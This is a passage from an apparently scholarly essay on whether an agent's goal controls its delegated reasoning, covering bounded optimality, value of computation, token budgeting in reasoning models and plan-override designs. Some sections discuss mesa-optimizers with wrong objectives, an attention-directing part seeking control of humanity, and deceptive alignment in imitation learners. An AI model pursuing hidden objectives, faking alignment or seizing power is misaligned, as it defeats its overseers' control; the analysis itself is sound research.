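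The usual design would reward the bird only for eating. Sorg and colleagues added a second reward for actions the bird hadn't recently taken in its current situation, then searched for the balance between the two that led the bird to eat the most worms. A bird that couldn't plan at all moved at random, so the mixed reward made no difference to it. Nor did it help a bird that could plan eight or more steps ahead. For birds between these extremes it helped a great deal, in some cases as much as two more steps of planning.

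In a second experiment, the bird could plan as far ahead as it needed to but could see a worm only from the same square. With a reward for eating alone, it ate about one worm every 116,000 steps, far fewer than a bird moving at random. With the best mixed reward, which gave eating a weight of 0.147 and novelty a weight of 0.989, it ate one about every 13 steps. A bird that kept track of where it had already looked ate one about every 9 steps.

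These results answer Eli's second doubt, at least for simple agents. The designers could have given the bird their own goal, but it served that goal better when it mostly wanted something else. Such an aim could cause trouble later. If worms began to appear in only one corridor, the bird's taste for novelty would presumably keep sending it down the other two. Because the designers chose to reward novelty, they could change the reward if they noticed the problem. A mesa-objective would be harder to correct because nobody sets it directly.

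### Goals with limits

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questions how much conflict different goals would cause. Commenting on *Subsystem Alignment* (2018), an online version of Demski and Garrabrant's argument, Shah objects that they seem to assume that an agent's parts have long-term goals. A part could pursue its subgoal for a limited time, with a restricted set of actions, or only by familiar methods. When writing a blog post, for example, Shah aims to make it good, usually without thinking about how it serves any larger goal, but doesn't recheck every word or shorten every sentence as far as possible. Perhaps the subgoal includes a time limit, or perhaps Shah considers the larger goals again whenever an unusual strategy comes up.

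The objection is most convincing for subgoals that an agent sets deliberately, which Demski and Garrabrant already consider the easier case. When a search finds a mesa-optimizer, nobody has written a time limit into its objective. Training might favour limited objectives anyway, but Shah's example doesn't show that it would. Limits also reduce the damage a part can do, but a stair-builder that works for only an hour may still have the wrong goal and design stairs that don't suit the house.

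Another commenter, nostalgebraist, says that one of the machine learning models they work on only chooses which items to show a user, so not much could go wrong even if a superhuman intelligence took its place. David Manheim replies that the system still can't give such a component its full objective, however clever or simple the component is. Both points can be true, because a narrow output limits the harm from a bad choice but doesn't improve the choice.

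### A goal for steering attention

In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues that even an AI that only answers questions "needs goals in order to decide how to think". He is replying to the common suggestion that such an AI would be safe. The AI has to choose what information to acquire, which problem-solving strategies to use and how to improve its own code. A person who tells someone the time may not feel that they are pursuing a goal, but they rely on a watch they chose to buy and on skills they learned through curiosity as an infant.

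In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter reconstruct the argument as it applies to imitation learners, which act by predicting what a human would do. In their reconstruction, predicting very well sometimes requires deciding where to direct attention, and those decisions need a goal, which is accurate prediction. Most goals are easiest to achieve with complete control over humanity and its resources, so the part that directs attention would realize this and try to take control. In this version the part shares the system's aim of accurate prediction, and the danger comes from how far the part would go to achieve it.

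Cohen and Hutter object that seizing power is less useful for a short-term goal such as making an accurate prediction. Their main reply concerns how the attention-directing part would model the effects of its choices, which it must do to choose well. In a simple model, a choice affects the rest of the computation, which produces a prediction, and nothing after that matters. In a more complicated model, the choice changes the state of a physical computer on Earth and, through it, the outside world. Both models fit everything the part has observed, because its choices have never visibly affected anything outside the computation before the computation finished. Cohen and Hutter expect the part to adopt the simpler model, in which it cannot affect the outside world and so has no reason to try.

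To predict people, the part arguably already has to know a lot about Earth, which includes the computer it runs on. Cohen and Hutter reply that this knowledge covers only the choices the part actually makes. To compare its options, it also needs to know what would happen if it chose differently, and that requires extra rules for inserting an imaginary choice into its model of the computer.

This is a good reply for a system that makes isolated predictions. It is weaker for a system whose outputs affect its later inputs, such as one that runs software and reads the results, because the system's parts could then find evidence that their choices affect the outside world. Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion to imitation learners, and they regard artificial agents that plan over the long term as a serious danger.

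They make a similar reply to Yudkowsky's 2023 claim that any system able to simulate a human planning must itself contain the ability to plan. Simulating a planner doesn't require the system to carry out the plan. A subroutine might work out which emails and payments would get a batch of computers made, but the computers won't exist unless something sends the emails and makes the payments.

Cohen and Hutter also doubt that deceptive alignment would last in an imitation learner. A deceptive network would need one part to predict human behaviour and another to determine whether to output the prediction. During training the second part would always have to let the prediction through, which a constant could do just as well. Further training should therefore remove that part or repurpose it for something more useful. They don't consider this argument conclusive, partly because it depends on the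 network's design.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

An agent can also delegate to a later version of itself. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak model an agent that chooses, at each step, an action and the policy that will make its next choice. Tom Everitt and colleagues showed in 2016 that the ability to change its own policy does not harm a perfectly rational agent that judges the future by its current utility function. Tětek and colleagues examine what happens when the agent's choices are only close to the best.

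The agent gets between 0 and 1 unit of utility at each step and discounts the future, so that each step of delay multiplies the value of a unit by a factor γ below 1. The most it can expect in total is 1/(1 − γ). It counts as an ε-optimizer at the start if its expected total is within ε of the best possible. Tětek and colleagues prove that by step t, replacing its original policy may have cost the agent as much as the smaller of

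ε/γ^(t−1) and 1/(1 − γ)

in expected future utility, measured from that step. The first of these quantities grows exponentially with t, and the second is everything the agent could have gained. The proof rests on discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) × δ at the start, so a small initial allowance can cover an enormous later loss.

For example, let ε be 0.01 and γ be 0.9, so the agent can expect at most 10 units. Suppose it takes the rewarding action for 66 steps, handing over to a new policy at each step, and its policies take a worthless action at every step from 67 onward. The loss measured from the start is 10 × 0.9^66, or about 0.0096, which is within the allowance of 0.01, but the loss measured from step 67 is the full 10 units.

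Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time, that the changes have no direct effect on its utility or surroundings, and that no human can correct it. They also assume an unlimited future, exponential discounting and a clear boundary between the agent and its environment. Their result describes the worst case, and they don't claim that every such agent would do this badly. Under the same assumptions, an agent that optimizes perfectly but has slightly wrong beliefs, a slightly wrong utility function or too high a discount rate may lose value, but its performance doesn't get worse over time. It never adopts a policy that looks worse by its own standards.

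The result in the example depends more on discounting than on self-modification. A fixed program that counted its steps and stopped choosing the rewarded action after the 66th would also be within 0.01 of the best at the start. An agent that was still within ε of the best at every later step, judged from that step, could never lose more than ε. The result therefore applies to agents that meet the standard at the beginning but may not meet it later. It also concerns falling performance, not new aims, since the later policies in the example only stop choosing the rewarded action.

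## The case that a goal can govern through design and scheduling

The regress argument shows that some of an agent's thinking has to run without the goal choosing each step. According to the alignment argument, some of it may also run towards a different end. A third position is that delegation is unavoidable but the agent loses no control worth having. On this view, a goal governs an agent's thinking if it determines which program the agent runs, which parts of that program run, and when those parts start and stop. The steps inside a part matter only through the results they produce.

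### Choosing a program instead of an action

Russell and Subramanian state this view formally. They start with a machine M, which can run a finite set of programs, L_M. Each program l in that set fixes what the agent does at every moment for every possible history of inputs, including the moments when it does nothing because it is still computing. In a given environment, this behaviour produces a history of events, and the utility function scores that history. If the agent might face any of several environments, **E**, each with some probability, then V(l, M, **E**) is the program's average score across them, weighted by those probabilities. A bounded-optimal program is

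l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), taken over all l in L_M,

or in words, a program that no other program the machine can run would beat on average.

Perfect rationality has almost the same definition, except that it takes the maximum over every conceivable pattern of behaviour, including those that no program on M could produce. The definition of bounded optimality needs no separate penalty for thinking, because a slow program leaves the agent idle while its environment changes, and the program's score already reflects that.

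A designer who picks one program for thousands of decisions can justify a rough rule, because finding the ideal computations each time would take too long. If an agent instead had to find the best deliberation for a single decision, it would be hard to defend any computations other than the best ones for that decision. Russell and Subramanian compare the move from choosing actions to choosing programs with the shift in ethics from judging individual acts by their consequences to judging general rules, although philosophers made that shift for other reasons.

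### Three rules and an uncertain deadline

Their main example is an agent with three decision rules that it can run but not inspect. Each rule has a quality, which is the expected reward from acting on its output, and a running time in seconds. Written as (quality, running time), the rules are r₁ = (0.2, 2), r₂ = (0.5, 5) and r₃ = (0.7, 7). A program is a list of rules to run in order. At the deadline, the agent acts on the output of the highest-quality rule it has completed, and it gets nothing if it has completed none.

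Suppose the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds. If the agent runs all three rules in order, r₁ finishes after 2 seconds and r₂ after 7, and r₃ would finish after 14, which is too late. The deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds with probability 0.5 and between 7 and 10 seconds with probability 0.3, so the program is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The same calculation gives the values of the other programs that run the rules in order of quality.

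| Program | Rules finish after (seconds) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 2 | 0.16 |
| r₃ | 7 | 0.21 |
| r₁, r₃ | 2, 9 | 0.21 |
| r₂ | 5 | 0.25 |
| r₁, r₂ | 2, 7 | 0.25 |
| r₂, r₃ | 5, 12 | 0.25 |
| r₁, r₂, r₃ | 2, 7, 14 | 0.25 |

Four programs tie for the best result. Adding r₃ after r₂ makes no difference because r₃ never finishes in time. Running r₁ before r₂ gives the agent something to act on between 2 and 5 seconds, but it delays r₂ by 2 seconds. With these numbers, the gain (3 seconds at 0.2) equals the loss (2 seconds at 0.3). The most accurate rule on its own does worse than the middle one.

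If the agent knows the deadline, it needs to run only one rule. Russell and Subramanian prove that the best program is the highest-quality rule that finishes in time, which is r₂ for a deadline of 6 seconds and r₃ for a deadline of 8. A single rule is also enough when there is no deadline but each second of running time reduces the result's value by a fixed amount c. The best rule is the one with the highest quality after subtracting c for each second it runs. If c is 0.05, the three rules have net values of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.35, so the agent should run r₃. Each rule provides 0.1 of quality per second of running time, so if c is above 0.1, none is worth running.

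The rules contain no information about deadlines or costs. The goal influences the agent's thinking through the rules' quality figures and the choice of which rules to run. If the goal changed, the rules would still produce the same outputs, but their quality figures would change, and a designer who recalculated the best program might drop some of them. However, the choice is limited to the rules available.

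Russell and Subramanian also simulated a mail-sorting machine that has to read the postcode on each letter before the next one arrives. They had 40 neural networks to choose from, and the slower ones were more accurate. At the best arrival rate, about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. The advantage grew as arrival times became less predictable.

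The argument extends to rules that a learning algorithm finds. Suppose that, for each running time, the algorithm finds a rule whose quality is within ε of the best possible, and that it estimates each rule's quality to within ε_q. Then, with high probability, the resulting program falls short of the bounded-optimal one by at most ε + 2ε_q, which is 0.04 if ε is 0.02 and ε_q is 0.01.

The bound holds however the rules work internally. One of them could be a mesa-optimizer with a strange objective, and acting on its output would still serve the top-level goal almost as well, on average, as the best rule of the same speed. This is a direct reply to the alignment argument, but it assumes the agent meets the same mix of situations in use as in training. Russell and Subramanian themselves call that kind of assumption too restrictive, partly because an agent that learns may change the situations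 it faces later.

### What one more computation is worth

A fixed list of rules is the simplest kind of schedule. A program can also choose each computation based on the results of earlier ones. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald developed a formula for the expected value of a single step of search in a game. The general concept is the value of computation, which *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines as the expected improvement in the agent's decision from performing a computation and then continuing in the best possible way, minus a penalty for all the computations involved.

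Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, treat the choice of computations as a decision problem whose state is the list of results so far. At each step, the agent can run another computation or stop and take the option with the highest estimated utility. Each computation lowers its payoff by c, so if it stops after N computations, its payoff is that estimate minus cN. The best policy maximizes expected payoff. Hay and colleagues prove that the average number of computations under this policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by c.

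In one of their examples, an agent chooses between an option worth 1/2 and an option equally likely to be worth 1/3 or 2/3. The agent can simulate the second option, and each simulation succeeds with probability equal to that option's worth. Knowing the true worth would improve the agent's choice by 1/12 on average, so if each simulation reduces the agent's payoff by 0.005, the best policy runs fewer than 17 simulations on average. There is no fixed maximum, because successes and failures could keep cancelling out.

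To find the best policy, an agent generally has to consider long sequences of possible results, so many programs use a one-step approximation, which values each computation as if it were the last one before acting. In the example, a success would raise the estimate for the second option to 5/9, and a failure would lower it to 4/9. The first simulation is therefore worth half the difference between 5/9 and 1/2, or about 0.028, and a one-step agent will run it.

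Suppose the simulation succeeds. Another success would only confirm the agent's preference for the second option, and a failure would make the two options equal, so neither result would improve its choice. A one-step agent therefore values the next simulation at zero and stops. But two failures in a row, which have a probability of 2/9, would put the first option ahead by 1/18. The chance to switch is worth about 0.012 to the agent, and two more simulations would reduce its payoff by 0.01, so it stopped too soon.

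Hay and colleagues prove that the one-step policy may stop computing earlier than the best policy would, but never later. They propose a less short-sighted policy for problems in which each computation provides information about only one option.

The value of a computation also depends on the agent's other options. In another of their examples, the first option is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, the second is worth either 0.25 or 1.75, and finding out either value reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2. A third option has a known value. If that value is −1, the agent should check the first option first, which gives an expected payoff of 1.05, compared with 1.01 for starting with the second. If it is 1, the agent should start with the second, which gives 1.20 rather than 1.14. Scoring each computation separately could not give the right order in both cases, so a part with information only about its own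 option can't determine how urgently the agent needs its work.

A scheduler can also optimize for the wrong objective. Many Go programs have chosen which moves to simulate by a rule designed for slot machines, where a player loses money on every poor choice. Simulating a bad move uses only computing time, so programs that follow this rule too rarely examine moves that look bad at first. Hay and colleagues got better results in Go from rules based on the value of computation.

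Even a poor approximation can be useful. Russell and Wefald show that the one-step assumption is "untenable in general", but their Othello program, which relies on it, soundly beat an alpha-beta program that used the same evaluation function, while examining significantly fewer positions. The goal controls such a program more closely than it controls a fixed list of rules, because the program estimates how much each step of search will improve its choice of move. The program does not estimate the value of the calculations that produce those estimates.

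### When to stop and what to run next

An agent can control an anytime algorithm (a term Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced in 1988) by deciding when to stop it. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) gives the example of a doctor who needs a diagnosis before choosing a treatment, while the patient's prospects steadily worsen. The doctor should stop the algorithm when the harm from another second's delay would outweigh the improvement in the decision.

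In one model, the answer has a value of 1 − e^(−kt) after t seconds, and each second of delay reduces the net value by c. The best time to stop is then ln(k/c)/k. If k is 0.1 and c is 0.04, the agent should compute for 9.16 seconds, for a net value of 0.23. If c doubles to 0.08, it should stop after 2.23 seconds, and the net value falls to 0.02. The agent applies the formula once, in about a hundredth of a second, and doesn't need to know how the algorithm works.

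Horvitz and Breese also ask how long an agent should spend planning a computation before it starts. In another model, the answer has a value of 1 − 1/(kt) after t seconds of work, and planning raises k. Suppose k starts at 2 and rises by 1 for each second of planning. If each second of delay lowers the value by 0.01, the agent should plan for about 2.6 seconds and then work for about 4.6. If each second lowers it by 0.125 or more, the agent shouldn't plan at all, because tighter control over its own thinking would leave it worse off by the standard of its own goal.

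A faster machine can make up for not knowing the deadline. In a construction that Russell developed with Shlomo Zilberstein in 1991, the agent runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, then 8, and so on. With the three rules above, it would run nothing, then r₁, then r₁ again, then r₃. On a machine four times as fast, r₃ would finish after 2.75 seconds, and the agent would always have an answer at least as good as that of an agent running r₁ and r₂ on the original machine.

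Zilberstein and Russell later studied systems in which some components use the output of others. Dividing time between tasks is NP-complete in general, as Conitzer and Sandholm proved, but Zilberstein and Russell found a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the system. It works when the components form a tree and each takes input from at most a fixed number of others.

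Scheduling can matter far more than it does in these examples. In *Learning Heuristic Selection with Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Speck, Biedenkapp and colleagues study planning programs that use several heuristics, each of which estimates how far a situation is from the goal. At each step, the planner picks a heuristic and explores the situation with the lowest estimate. They prove that choosing the heuristic based on how the search is going can work exponentially better than fixing the choice in advance.

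Their proof uses a problem with two first moves, A and B. A leads to a situation one move from the goal, while B leads to about 2^n dead ends, where n grows with the size of the problem's description. The first heuristic estimates A's distance to the goal as 5 and B's as 3. The second estimates A's as 3 and B's as 4, and both estimate every dead end's as 1. If the planner uses the first heuristic to choose between A and B, it explores B. Every dead end then looks closer than A by either heuristic, so the planner must explore all of them before it returns to A.

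A simple scheduler avoids this by using whichever heuristic currently has the lower average estimate. The averages are 4 and 3.5, so it uses the second heuristic, explores A and finds the goal. A planner that always used the second heuristic would do just as well on this problem. But any planner whose choice ignores the state of the search will choose wrongly either here or when the two sets of estimates are swapped. The theorem shows that a schedule fixed in advance can fail badly, but it doesn't show that the averaging rule works in general.

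Speck and colleagues also trained a scheduler by reinforcement learning and tested it on 600 problems from six planning domains, with four heuristics available. It solved 505 on average, compared with 488 for taking the heuristics in turn and 425 for the best single heuristic. Choosing the best single heuristic for each problem with hindsight would have solved 489. They rewarded the scheduler for exploring as few situations as possible, regardless of the quality of the plans it found, so the reward would be a proxy for what a designer who cared about good plans wanted.

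### The burden on the designer

Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, accepts bounded optimality as the right aim for designing agents but raises two difficulties. The first is that finding the best program is usually intractable. The designer must still solve this problem, though only once rather than at every decision.

The task grows quickly. A mail sorter with 40 networks has about a trillion possible sequences in order of increasing quality. Russell and Subramanian's algorithm needs only on the order of a million steps, because the networks are black boxes and the agent only has to run them one after another. Nobody has a comparable shortcut for a chess program. Russell and Subramanian admit that they studied only very simple agents and that strict bounded optimality is probably out of reach for richer ones.

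They offer a weaker standard called asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, for some constant k, the program running on a machine k times as fast does at least as well as any other program on the original machine, in all sufficiently complex environments. This lets designers ignore constant factors, as computer scientists do when they compare algorithms, although the standard means little if k is enormous.

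A goal can still control a design process that misses the optimum. Stockfish's developers can't find the best possible chess program, but they keep the version that wins more games, so the goal still shapes the program. Their search may miss better programs, which makes Stockfish weaker at chess than it could be. A conflict of aims would arise only if the search also favoured parts that do well in tests for the wrong reasons.

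The second difficulty Das raises is that bounded optimality depends on the problems the designer expects. If those expectations are badly wrong, the program that is best for the expected problems may do poorly in practice. Das recommends testing programs on problems that are as realistic as possible. Das also points out that an agent with many tasks has to share its resources among them, so its best program may not be the best at any single task. A part that performs poorly in isolation may therefore be a sensible choice for the whole agent.

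This reply to the alignment argument is limited because it depends on which problems the designer expects. If the designer's set of environments contains only mazes with red doors, as in Hubinger and colleagues' example, bounded optimality gives no reason to prefer an agent that seeks doors to one that seeks red things. If the set includes mazes with blue doors, the agent that seeks red things scores worse. A deceptive program would also score badly if V covered everything the program would do after training, but designers have to estimate V from the tests they can run. The goal can therefore govern through the choice of program only as far as those estimates are accurate in the situations the agent will meet.

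### How current models ration their thinking

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each token, or short piece of text, that they read or write uses computation. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether such models can divide a limited supply of tokens sensibly. Each model got an exam of 5, 10 or 20 competition mathematics problems, with the points for each question and a token budget for the whole exam. The model had to score as many points as possible, and could answer in any order, skip questions or come back to them.

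Fan and colleagues tested seven models, none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. They ran five themselves from downloadable weights: the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen and the 8-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. The other two were preview versions of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Pro.

The models mostly worked through the questions in the order they appeared, with a correlation of 0.68 between exam order and working order. Point values had almost no influence on how many tokens the models used on a question, with correlations of 0.00, 0.04 and 0.11 for the three exam lengths. The models used more tokens on harder questions, but this effect weakened as the exams got longer. The five smaller models seriously attempted 80% of the questions in 5-question exams and 40% in 20-question exams.

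Solving the questions in order would be reasonable if the early ones offered the most points per token. To check this, Fan and colleagues had each model attempt every question separately with a generous budget, then used the results to estimate how many points per token it could earn on each. On exams of 10 questions with random point values, the questions the models worked on matched those offering the most points per token no more often than chance. The models also used 32% of their tokens on questions they had failed to solve even with the generous budget.

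The habit lowered scores. When easy questions carried the most points, the two DeepSeek-V4 models scored 16 to 19 points lower on average with the hard questions first. On 20-question exams, all seven models did worse with a shared token budget than when they got each question separately with a twentieth of the tokens. The average gap was 5.0 points, part of which may have come from having many questions in one prompt. On 5-question exams, the shared budget gave slightly better results.

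Asking the models to plan their token use helped them spread their effort across more questions, but it didn't help them choose where to put that effort. On the longest exams, the share of questions that the five smaller models seriously attempted rose from 40% to 54%. They still followed the order of the exam almost as closely as they had without planning, and the small correlation between points and effort fell from 0.16 to 0.08. In these tests, telling the models the goal and the budget was not enough to make the goal govern how they spent their tokens.

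Training can teach a model, to some extent, when more reasoning is worthwhile. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes a method by Nicolò De Sabbata and colleagues that rewards a model for reasoning that makes the correct answer more likely and subtracts a penalty for each token. Models trained this way wrote less for easy problems and more for hard ones.

In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to begin each answer by choosing between almost no reasoning, brief reasoning and long reasoning. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, it used 41% fewer tokens than the original model, and its accuracy fell from 0.796 to 0.782. Without safeguards, a model trained this way can come to make the same choice every time, because a slight early advantage for one option reinforces itself. This happened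 to an earlier version with two options on number puzzles that were all about equally hard. Both methods teach a model how much to think about one problem, but don't require it to weigh that problem against others that need the same tokens.

A separate controller is another way to give the goal more influence. In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) at Meta built an agent in which one process assigns work and others carry it out. The controller repeatedly updates a short summary of progress, proposes what to do next, judges which proposal is worth the resources it would use, and sends instructions to the workers. A language model makes this judgement informally, without calculating a value. Dahal and colleagues compared this agent with a simpler one that had the same workers but chose each action in a single step after reading the whole history of the run.

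They tested three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, on four benchmarks. With the largest budgets, the agent with the separate controller scored higher in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 3.6 to 4.2 points depending on the benchmark. On ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and behaviour, the largest budget was 1,200 calls to the model. With GPT-5.5, the agent with the separate controller passed 71.5% of the tests, compared with 63.7% for the simpler agent and 58.0% for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

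The controller's calls count towards the budget, so it can lower the agent's score by leaving too few calls for the task itself. With Opus 4.8 and only 400 calls, the agent with the controller scored 56.6% on ProgramBench and the simpler agent 62.7%. With 1,200 calls, the agent with the controller scored higher, at 67.2% to 65.3%. Horvitz and Breese's model predicts this pattern, since planning is worthwhile only when the agent has enough time left to benefit from it.

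The agent with the controller may do better partly because it works longer. With GPT-5.5, it used nearly all of its 1,200 calls, while the simpler agent stopped after about 18%. Extra work can't be the whole explanation, because with Opus 4.8 the simpler agent doubled its calls as its budget grew but gained less than 3 points. Dahal and colleagues did not test which feature of the controller produced the advantage.

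Dahal and colleagues' results don't contradict those of Fan and colleagues, who studied different models without a separate controller. Dahal and colleagues gave their agents one problem at a time, so it remains unknown whether a controller like theirs would lead a model to work on the most valuable questions first.

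## The case that a goal governs if it would step in when needed

A goal can matter to what an agent does even when the agent isn't thinking about it. Someone who drives the same road to work every day may never think about arriving on time, but would look for another route if the road flooded. Some philosophers hold that a goal governs such a habit as long as the agent would correct the habit if it stopped serving the goal. On this view, an agent can leave most of its thinking to habits and rules without losing control of it.

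### Goals on standby

Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and Morality*, describes a tennis player whose obsession with winning spoils his game. On a professional's advice, he learns to care about the play itself. His game improves, and he would have dropped the new attitude if it hadn't. He no longer thinks about winning during a match, but he keeps the attitude because it helps him win.

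Railton applies the idea to happiness and then to morality. Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best results. Railton's sophisticated consequentialist has a standing commitment to a life with the best results but not to any particular way of making decisions. In an emergency, for instance, stopping to compare outcomes may lead to a worse one.

Railton states the condition on such a person in two ways. A sophisticated hedonist, whose goal is happiness, "would not act as he does if it were not compatible with" a life that really brings him the most happiness. Juan, a devoted husband who also wants to do what is right, would "seek to lead a different sort of life" if he did not think his own was morally defensible. The first condition depends on the facts and the second on what Juan believes, so if he were badly wrong about the effects of his life, he could meet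 his condition and still work against his goal for years. Railton accepts that people can only try to meet the hedonist's stricter condition, and that imperfect information alone makes full success very unlikely.

Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, object that this kind of commitment still spoils friendship. They trace the problem to the conditions that govern the relationship, not just to the friend's motives. If they are right, a goal can change the nature of a friendship even when neither friend is thinking about it, which suggests that a goal that would step in only when needed has influence even before it does.

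In *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2000) uses a similar idea to defend economics. Economists often explain behaviour by self-interest, but people who vote, return calls and help their friends are usually just following custom. Pettit argues that self-interest has "virtual" control over such behaviour. People follow custom until an action threatens to push them below some acceptable level of personal advantage, which varies from person to person. Then "alarm bells" make them consider their own interests, and they usually, though not always, act on those interests.

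Pettit compares self-interest to posts on either side of a ball rolling in a straight line. The posts explain why the ball would stay on course if something pushed it, even though they don't make it roll and it never touches them if nothing disturbs it. *Rules, Equilibria and Virtual Control* (Hindriks, 2021), which challenges Pettit's theory on empirical grounds, summarizes it as the claim that rules explain why social regularities persist and self-interest explains why they are resilient.

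Pettit finds the same thought in the philosopher David Lewis, who wrote that if a habit stopped serving the agent's desires, it "would at once be overridden and corrected by conscious reasoning". Lewis adds that the agent's own beliefs determine whether the habit serves those desires, so his condition has the same weakness as Juan's.

R. M. Hare's theory of moral thinking, which he discusses in *Moral Conflicts* (1978), has a more definite trigger. At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles such as "do not lie". At the critical level, they work out what would best satisfy everyone's preferences, which takes more time, knowledge and impartiality than they usually have. Hare thinks they should reason critically when they choose their principles and when those principles conflict. Conflicts are easy to notice, since a person who can't keep a promise without lying will know something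 is wrong. But if all the relevant principles recommend the same harmful act, there is no conflict to prompt critical thinking.

### Plans that filter options

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned the idea into a design for artificial agents. An agent that keeps weighing every option may always act too late. To avoid this, the agent's existing plans limit what it thinks about. Once it plans to attend a meeting, it can work out how to get there and ignore options that would make it miss the meeting.

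New options come from one component that searches for ways to fill in the agent's unfinished plans and another that monitors changes in the surroundings for opportunities and threats. A filter then removes options that conflict with existing plans. The filter has to use much less computation than deliberation, so it may be "leaky", letting some conflicting options through, or "clogged", blocking some that don't conflict.

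With only a filter, the agent would never consider options that conflict with its plans, so Bratman and colleagues add an override. The override lists conditions under which a conflicting option deserves attention anyway. If an option meets one of them, the agent weighs it against the plan it conflicts with, and may still keep the plan.

They illustrate the design with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie plans to fix a faulty display by replacing its picture tube, so she sets off with a new one. The table shows six things that might happen when she arrives.

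| What Rosie finds | Does the override fire? | What deliberation favours | Was that the right response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contrast is off | Yes | Turning it up | Yes, because this is far cheaper than a new tube |
| The old tube is repairable | Yes | Repairing it, by a small margin | No, because deciding costs more than the repair saves |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Yes | Keeping the plan | No, because she deliberates for nothing |
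| There is a spare tube, worse than hers | No | Keeping the plan | Yes |
| There is a spare tube, slightly better than hers and easy to compare | No | Using the spare | No, because she misses a cheap improvement |
| There is a spare tube, slightly better than hers, but comparing them would displace important work | No | Using the spare | Yes, although she installs the worse tube |

No override could respond correctly every time. Bratman and colleagues point out that if an agent deliberated only when this would lead to a worthwhile change, it might as well skip the deliberation and adopt the new option. The override would already have had to work out that the new option was better. Designers therefore have to accept either more needless deliberation or more missed improvements. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should reconsider whenever an alternative to replacement turns up, although this will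 sometimes waste her time. If two tubes usually differ very little, she should ignore the spare, although she'll occasionally miss a better one.

Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might adjust its own override, making it less sensitive after too much fruitless deliberation and more sensitive after too many missed opportunities. Missed opportunities are harder to detect. Rosie has a record of every deliberation that changed nothing, but when she ignores a better tube, she may never find out that it was better. An agent that learned only from the errors it noticed would therefore tend to make its override too insensitive.

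### Choosing what sets off the alarm

Bratman and colleagues leave open what conditions the override should contain. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, reviews later attempts to specify them, many of which use a simulation called Tileworld. An agent moves around a grid and scores points by pushing tiles into holes, while new holes keep appearing. Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette built an agent whose override fires when a new hole is worth more than the current target by at least a set margin. In one version, when the agent deliberates, it estimates each hole's value as

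score / (distance from agent to hole + 2 × total distance from hole to the tiles it needs).

An example with invented numbers shows how the override can trigger unnecessary deliberation or miss a better option. Suppose the agent is heading for a hole worth 6 points, 10 steps away, that needs one tile from a square 1 step from the hole. The hole's estimated value is 6/12, or 0.5. The override fires if a new hole is worth over 3 points more than the target. If a 10-point hole appears 36 steps away, with its tile 2 steps from it, the override fires. But the new hole's value is only 10/40, or 0.25, so the agent deliberates and keeps its target. If a 6-point hole appears 2 steps away instead, with its tile 2 steps from it, its value is 6/6, or 1, which is twice the target's. The override doesn't fire, because both holes are worth 6 points.

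As a remedy, Cariani proposes that the override should fire when an option is much better in at least one respect that the agent can assess with almost no computation. Each respect has its own threshold. For example, if the agent also reconsiders for any hole more than 5 steps nearer than its target, it will notice the 6-point hole 2 steps away. Cariani objects that comparing the overall desirability of the two options instead would take about as much computation as deliberating.

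The proposal still allows both kinds of error. Adding another respect can only make the override fire more often, so the agent will still deliberate needlessly about the distant 10-point hole. The override can also miss an option that is moderately better in several respects. For example, an 8-point hole 6 steps away, whose tile is 1 step from it, has a value of 8/8, or 1, which is twice the target's value. But it is only 2 points higher and 4 steps nearer than the target, so it passes neither threshold.

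A simpler policy is to reconsider at fixed intervals, but how often an agent should do so depends on how fast the world changes. In experiments by David Kinny and Michael Georgeff, agents that never reconsidered before finishing a task did better when the world changed slowly, and agents that reconsidered at every step did best when it changed very fast.

### Good habits and bad actions

Even a well-designed override will sometimes let an agent do the wrong thing. In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad asks how to judge such cases. One paradox, which he calls the problem of rational irrationality, is that a sensible way of deciding can lead to an action that looks irrational. The other is the regress of deciding how to decide.

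Suppose someone books the first hotel room they find that costs less than $150, is within five miles of a conference, has three stars and offers breakfast. This saves effort, but the person may turn down an excellent $100 room six miles away and then book a barely acceptable one for nearly $150. The economist Frank Knight concluded in 1921 that it is rational "to be irrational, where deliberation and estimation cost more than they are worth". Thorstad wants to keep Knight's insight without the contradiction, and considers two common ways to do so.

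The first, weakening, lowers the standard for actions. The philosopher Michael Slote developed the view that an act is right if its results are good enough, so booking the acceptable room is right. Thorstad objects that this would allow a home seller to turn down a higher price that involved no extra delay or risk, just because the lower price was good enough. People also tend to withdraw their choices when someone shows them the mistake, which would be odd if the choices had been rational.

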